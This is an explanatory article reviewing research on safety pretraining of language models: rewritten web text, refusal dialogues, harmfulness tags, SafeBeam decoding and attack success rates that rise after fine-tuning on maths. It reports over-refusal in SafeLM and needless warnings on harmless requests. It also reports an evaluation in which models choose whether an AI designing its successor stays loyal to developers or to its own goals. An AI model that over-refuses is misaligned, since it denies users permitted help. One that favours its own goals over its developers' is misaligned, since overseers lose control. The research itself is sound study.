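The researchers first had to find the harmful text. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and they trained a small classifier on about 10,000 pages scored this way. To filter 600 billion tokens, they scored each page with both this classifier and a language model, and used the higher score. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. One model they tried but didn't adopt gave a page of children's Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

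The scoring instructions already favour caveats. Mild medical, legal or financial advice scores 2 if it has neither a professional's endorsement nor a disclaimer. The researchers could therefore have rewritten a page with a sensible headache remedy just because it had no disclaimer.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 to make a 100-billion-token collection called SafeWeb. The prompts asked for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. They also told the model to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, right before or after mentioning it. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which the parent calls the picture "very difficult and sad" before explaining it. Unlike most website notices, these warnings come in the middle of the text, where chatbots often put theirs.

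The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a collection of dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so the model saw many characters refuse. Llama then turned the dialogues into articles about the ethical point, and these articles form the Moral Education collection.

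### A harmfulness tag and a content warning

In some runs, the researchers also marked unsafe text with a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". The passage below is invented, and [TAG] stands for that token:

> They sold fake tickets outside the stadium for three summers. A cousin [TAG] printed them at home, copying the hologram from a sweet wrapper, and most buyers found out only at the gate. Nobody [TAG] reported it to the police.

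The tags go in at random positions and number 5% of the text's length, so a passage of about 40 words gets two. Safe text never contains them.

The tag differs from a content warning, which *Trigger Warnings* (2022) describes as a short phrase or keyword in front of a text. The practice began in online communities such as Tumblr and LiveJournal in the early 2000s. A warning for this passage might read "contains fraud", which would name the problem and give readers a chance to stop before they reached it. The tag doesn't name the problem, can come after the harmful part, and isn't meant for readers.

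The two should also teach a model different things. Because the tag appears at random in unsafe text and never in safe text, a model that predicts it perfectly would give it the probability

$$P(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{text is unsafe} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

If the opening about fake tickets makes the text 80% likely to be unsafe, the tag's probability is 4%. To predict the tag, the model therefore has to keep estimating how harmful the text is. A content warning, by contrast, comes before the story, so it mostly teaches the model that disturbing text tends to follow a warning. A model that learned only this would be more likely to write something disturbing after a warning.

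In a method called SafeBeam, Maini and colleagues use the tag's probability to guide the model as it writes. The model develops several continuations at once, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest. The user sees a safer answer without a warning.

### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils according to a classifier. For the base models, the researchers turned the requests into text to complete. They tested again after instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and once more after fine-tuning on school maths problems that had nothing to do with safety. Maini and colleagues report these rates:

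| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further tuning on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from the last row, with a small difference in rounding. About half of the fall came from the rewritten text, and the rest from the tags and SafeBeam.

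Tests of the instruction-tuned models alone would have suggested that pretraining hardly mattered. Training on maths problems then undid most of the safety training in both kinds of model. Maini and colleagues call the increase in the safety-pretrained models marginal, but a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% is hard to describe that way. Both models went most of the way back to the rate of their own base model. The base models were given a different test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pretraining determined how the models behaved once later training had been mostly undone.

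To find out which text helped, the researchers added one kind at a time and measured attack success after the maths tuning, without SafeBeam:

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 23.0% |

Filtering alone made the model somewhat less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten pages and the refusals each reduced attack success by more than moral education did, although the paper says moral education brought the largest gain. This is true whether the result for moral education is 20.0%, as in the paper's text, or 23.0%, as in its chart. The order of the additions could have affected the comparison, since moral education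 had less left to improve.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found another reason filtering may fail. They invented a small world of drugs and their effects so that they could control every sentence of the training text. They removed all sentences that led from a harmful effect to its cause, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B", but kept those that led from the drug to the effect. The model could often still work out the forbidden answer, and gave it up to 30.6% of the time when the researchers wrote the first word of its reply. This figure was 43.0% when they rewrote the harmful sentences as descriptions of dangerous behaviour instead of removing them. Rewriting therefore doesn't always help, although these rewrites came from fixed templates and were much cruder than SafeWeb's.

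### Over-refusal and the missing count of warnings

Text full of refusals could easily make a model over-refuse. Maini and colleagues found that their safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But Li and colleagues reported severe over-refusal in SafeLM, the version that Maini's team released. SafeLM was helpful on 88.7% of everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for a model that Li's team built with ordinary pretraining.

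The two models Li and colleagues compared had different fine-tuning data, which could explain the gap. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up from Maini's team, kept the fine-tuning the same and varied when the safety text entered pretraining. Models trained on this text from early on complied with harmless requests slightly more often, so the safety text is probably not the main cause of SafeLM's refusals.

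None of these tests counts warnings. In the test of 300 requests, the judge is told to count an answer as a partial refusal if it calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it. Needless warnings of this kind are therefore included in the refusal figures, while justified warnings in good answers aren't recorded. SafeWeb contains billions of tokens of warnings next to sensitive facts, so comparing the answers of models pretrained with and without SafeWeb would directly test whether a chat model can learn to warn from pretraining.

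The experiment shows that pretraining on text designed for the purpose can make a model less likely to fulfil harmful requests, but not that ordinary web text has the same effect. The ordinary pretraining data included disclaimers and content warnings from the web, yet the base model trained on it fulfilled 44.1% of the harmful requests. That model may have learned some caution from them, but a count of harmful answers doesn't distinguish refusals from off-topic replies.

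### Whether habits from pretraining last longer

An independent group has since repeated the durability test. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design, after giving both the same safety training. Fine-tuning on maths then raised the attack success rate from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2. These results point in the same direction as the original study's, but both rates after fine-tuning are much lower, perhaps partly because Shang and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token.

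SafeLM was also much less capable, averaging 27.4% on four general tests against 48.0% for SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues treat this as a possible effect of safety pretraining, but SmolLM2's longer pretraining is a more likely explanation. In Maini and colleagues' comparison, the model with ordinary pretraining did just as badly as the safety-pretrained ones. It scored 27.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6% in Shang and colleagues' study. The difference in pretraining also makes Shang and colleagues' durability results harder to interpret. Maini and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because its models had matched pretraining, even though the effect it found is smaller.

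The same study then gave an ordinary model some of this durability after its pretraining was over. SmolLM2 wrote its own continuations of prompts from the safety collections, and SafeLM's base model, the teacher, supplied its probabilities for each next token. Apart from a second term that preserved general abilities, training minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \parallel q_t)\right],$$

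where $y$ is the continuation that SmolLM2 wrote, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are its own and the teacher's probabilities for token $t$. After the maths tuning, attack success was 5.16%, compared with 14.16% for the usual safety training. When SmolLM2 learned from text that the teacher had written, the rate was 15.47%, and with a teacher that had got its safety only from post-training, it was 15.82%.

So a habit can last even if a model learns it after pretraining, though here the student had to learn it from a model that had picked it up during pretraining. But when the researchers replaced 20% or more of the maths problems with harmful question-answer pairs, the student was no safer than a model with the usual safety training, while SafeLM remained much safer than both.

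Maini and colleagues tried adding their harmfulness tags at different stages. After the maths tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the model with tags in pretraining and about 30% of the time on the model with tags only in instruction tuning. The second model also seems to have had ordinary pretraining, without the rewritten pages or refusals, so the timing of the tags explains only part of the difference.

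Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with safety labels of their own. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to 100 words and added a verdict after each one, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. Unlike the random tags, each verdict refers to the text just before it, and an unsafe verdict also ends the text. They put the labels into pretraining, SFT, both or neither, then had the models continue from the first few characters of a harmful answer:

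| Labels in pretraining | Labels in SFT | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining alone made the base model safer, but the benefit disappeared after ordinary SFT, which apparently stopped the model from using the habit it had learned. When SFT also included the labels, pretraining on them helped, and the habit withstood later fine-tuning on harmful examples better than one learned only in SFT. This resistance required the developer to intervene. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new fine-tuning data and made each reply open with the start of a verdict. Without these two measures, attack success after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

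The best time to introduce safety text during pretraining depends on how the model generates text and whether it is tuned afterwards. The follow-up from Maini's team introduced the safety text at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With normal text generation, base models were safest when it was introduced after 20% or 60%, while a start at around 20% worked best after the maths tuning. SafeBeam worked best when the tags were included from the beginning. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety text in total, but this didn't consistently make them safer.

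Safety text can also work when it is added very late in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well under pressure. They then asked the models questions with two possible actions, such as whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model with the added text chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without it. Without that prompt, the rate was 13.2% when the text ran through all of pretraining and 15.2% when it appeared only in the last 1%.

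These are choices about an AI's own conduct, not refusals or warnings, and the safety examples in post-training mostly covered other subjects. A habit probably survives more easily when later training doesn't address it. Not every effect survived. After post-training, a model pretrained on extra stories of badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model without added stories.

### Ordinary content warnings as a possible source

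No published study appears to have tested whether chat models learned to warn from the content warnings that people write. Research on these warnings has mostly trained software to assign them. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) point out that writers usually attach a warning to a whole document, so it is unclear which passage prompted it. They collected 4,135 passages to test whether people and classifiers could locate the cause, and found that people's judgements were subjective. A language model trained on a long story with a warning at the top has the same difficulty connecting the warning to the passage that prompted it.

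Researchers could test the idea by pretraining two models, one with the warnings stripped from fan fiction and similar text and one with them left in. They would then fine-tune both in the same way and count the warnings in their answers. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Adding extra content warnings in the last 1% of pretraining would take far less, but it would only show whether such warnings can teach a chatbot to warn, and a model already trained on millions of them might not change much.
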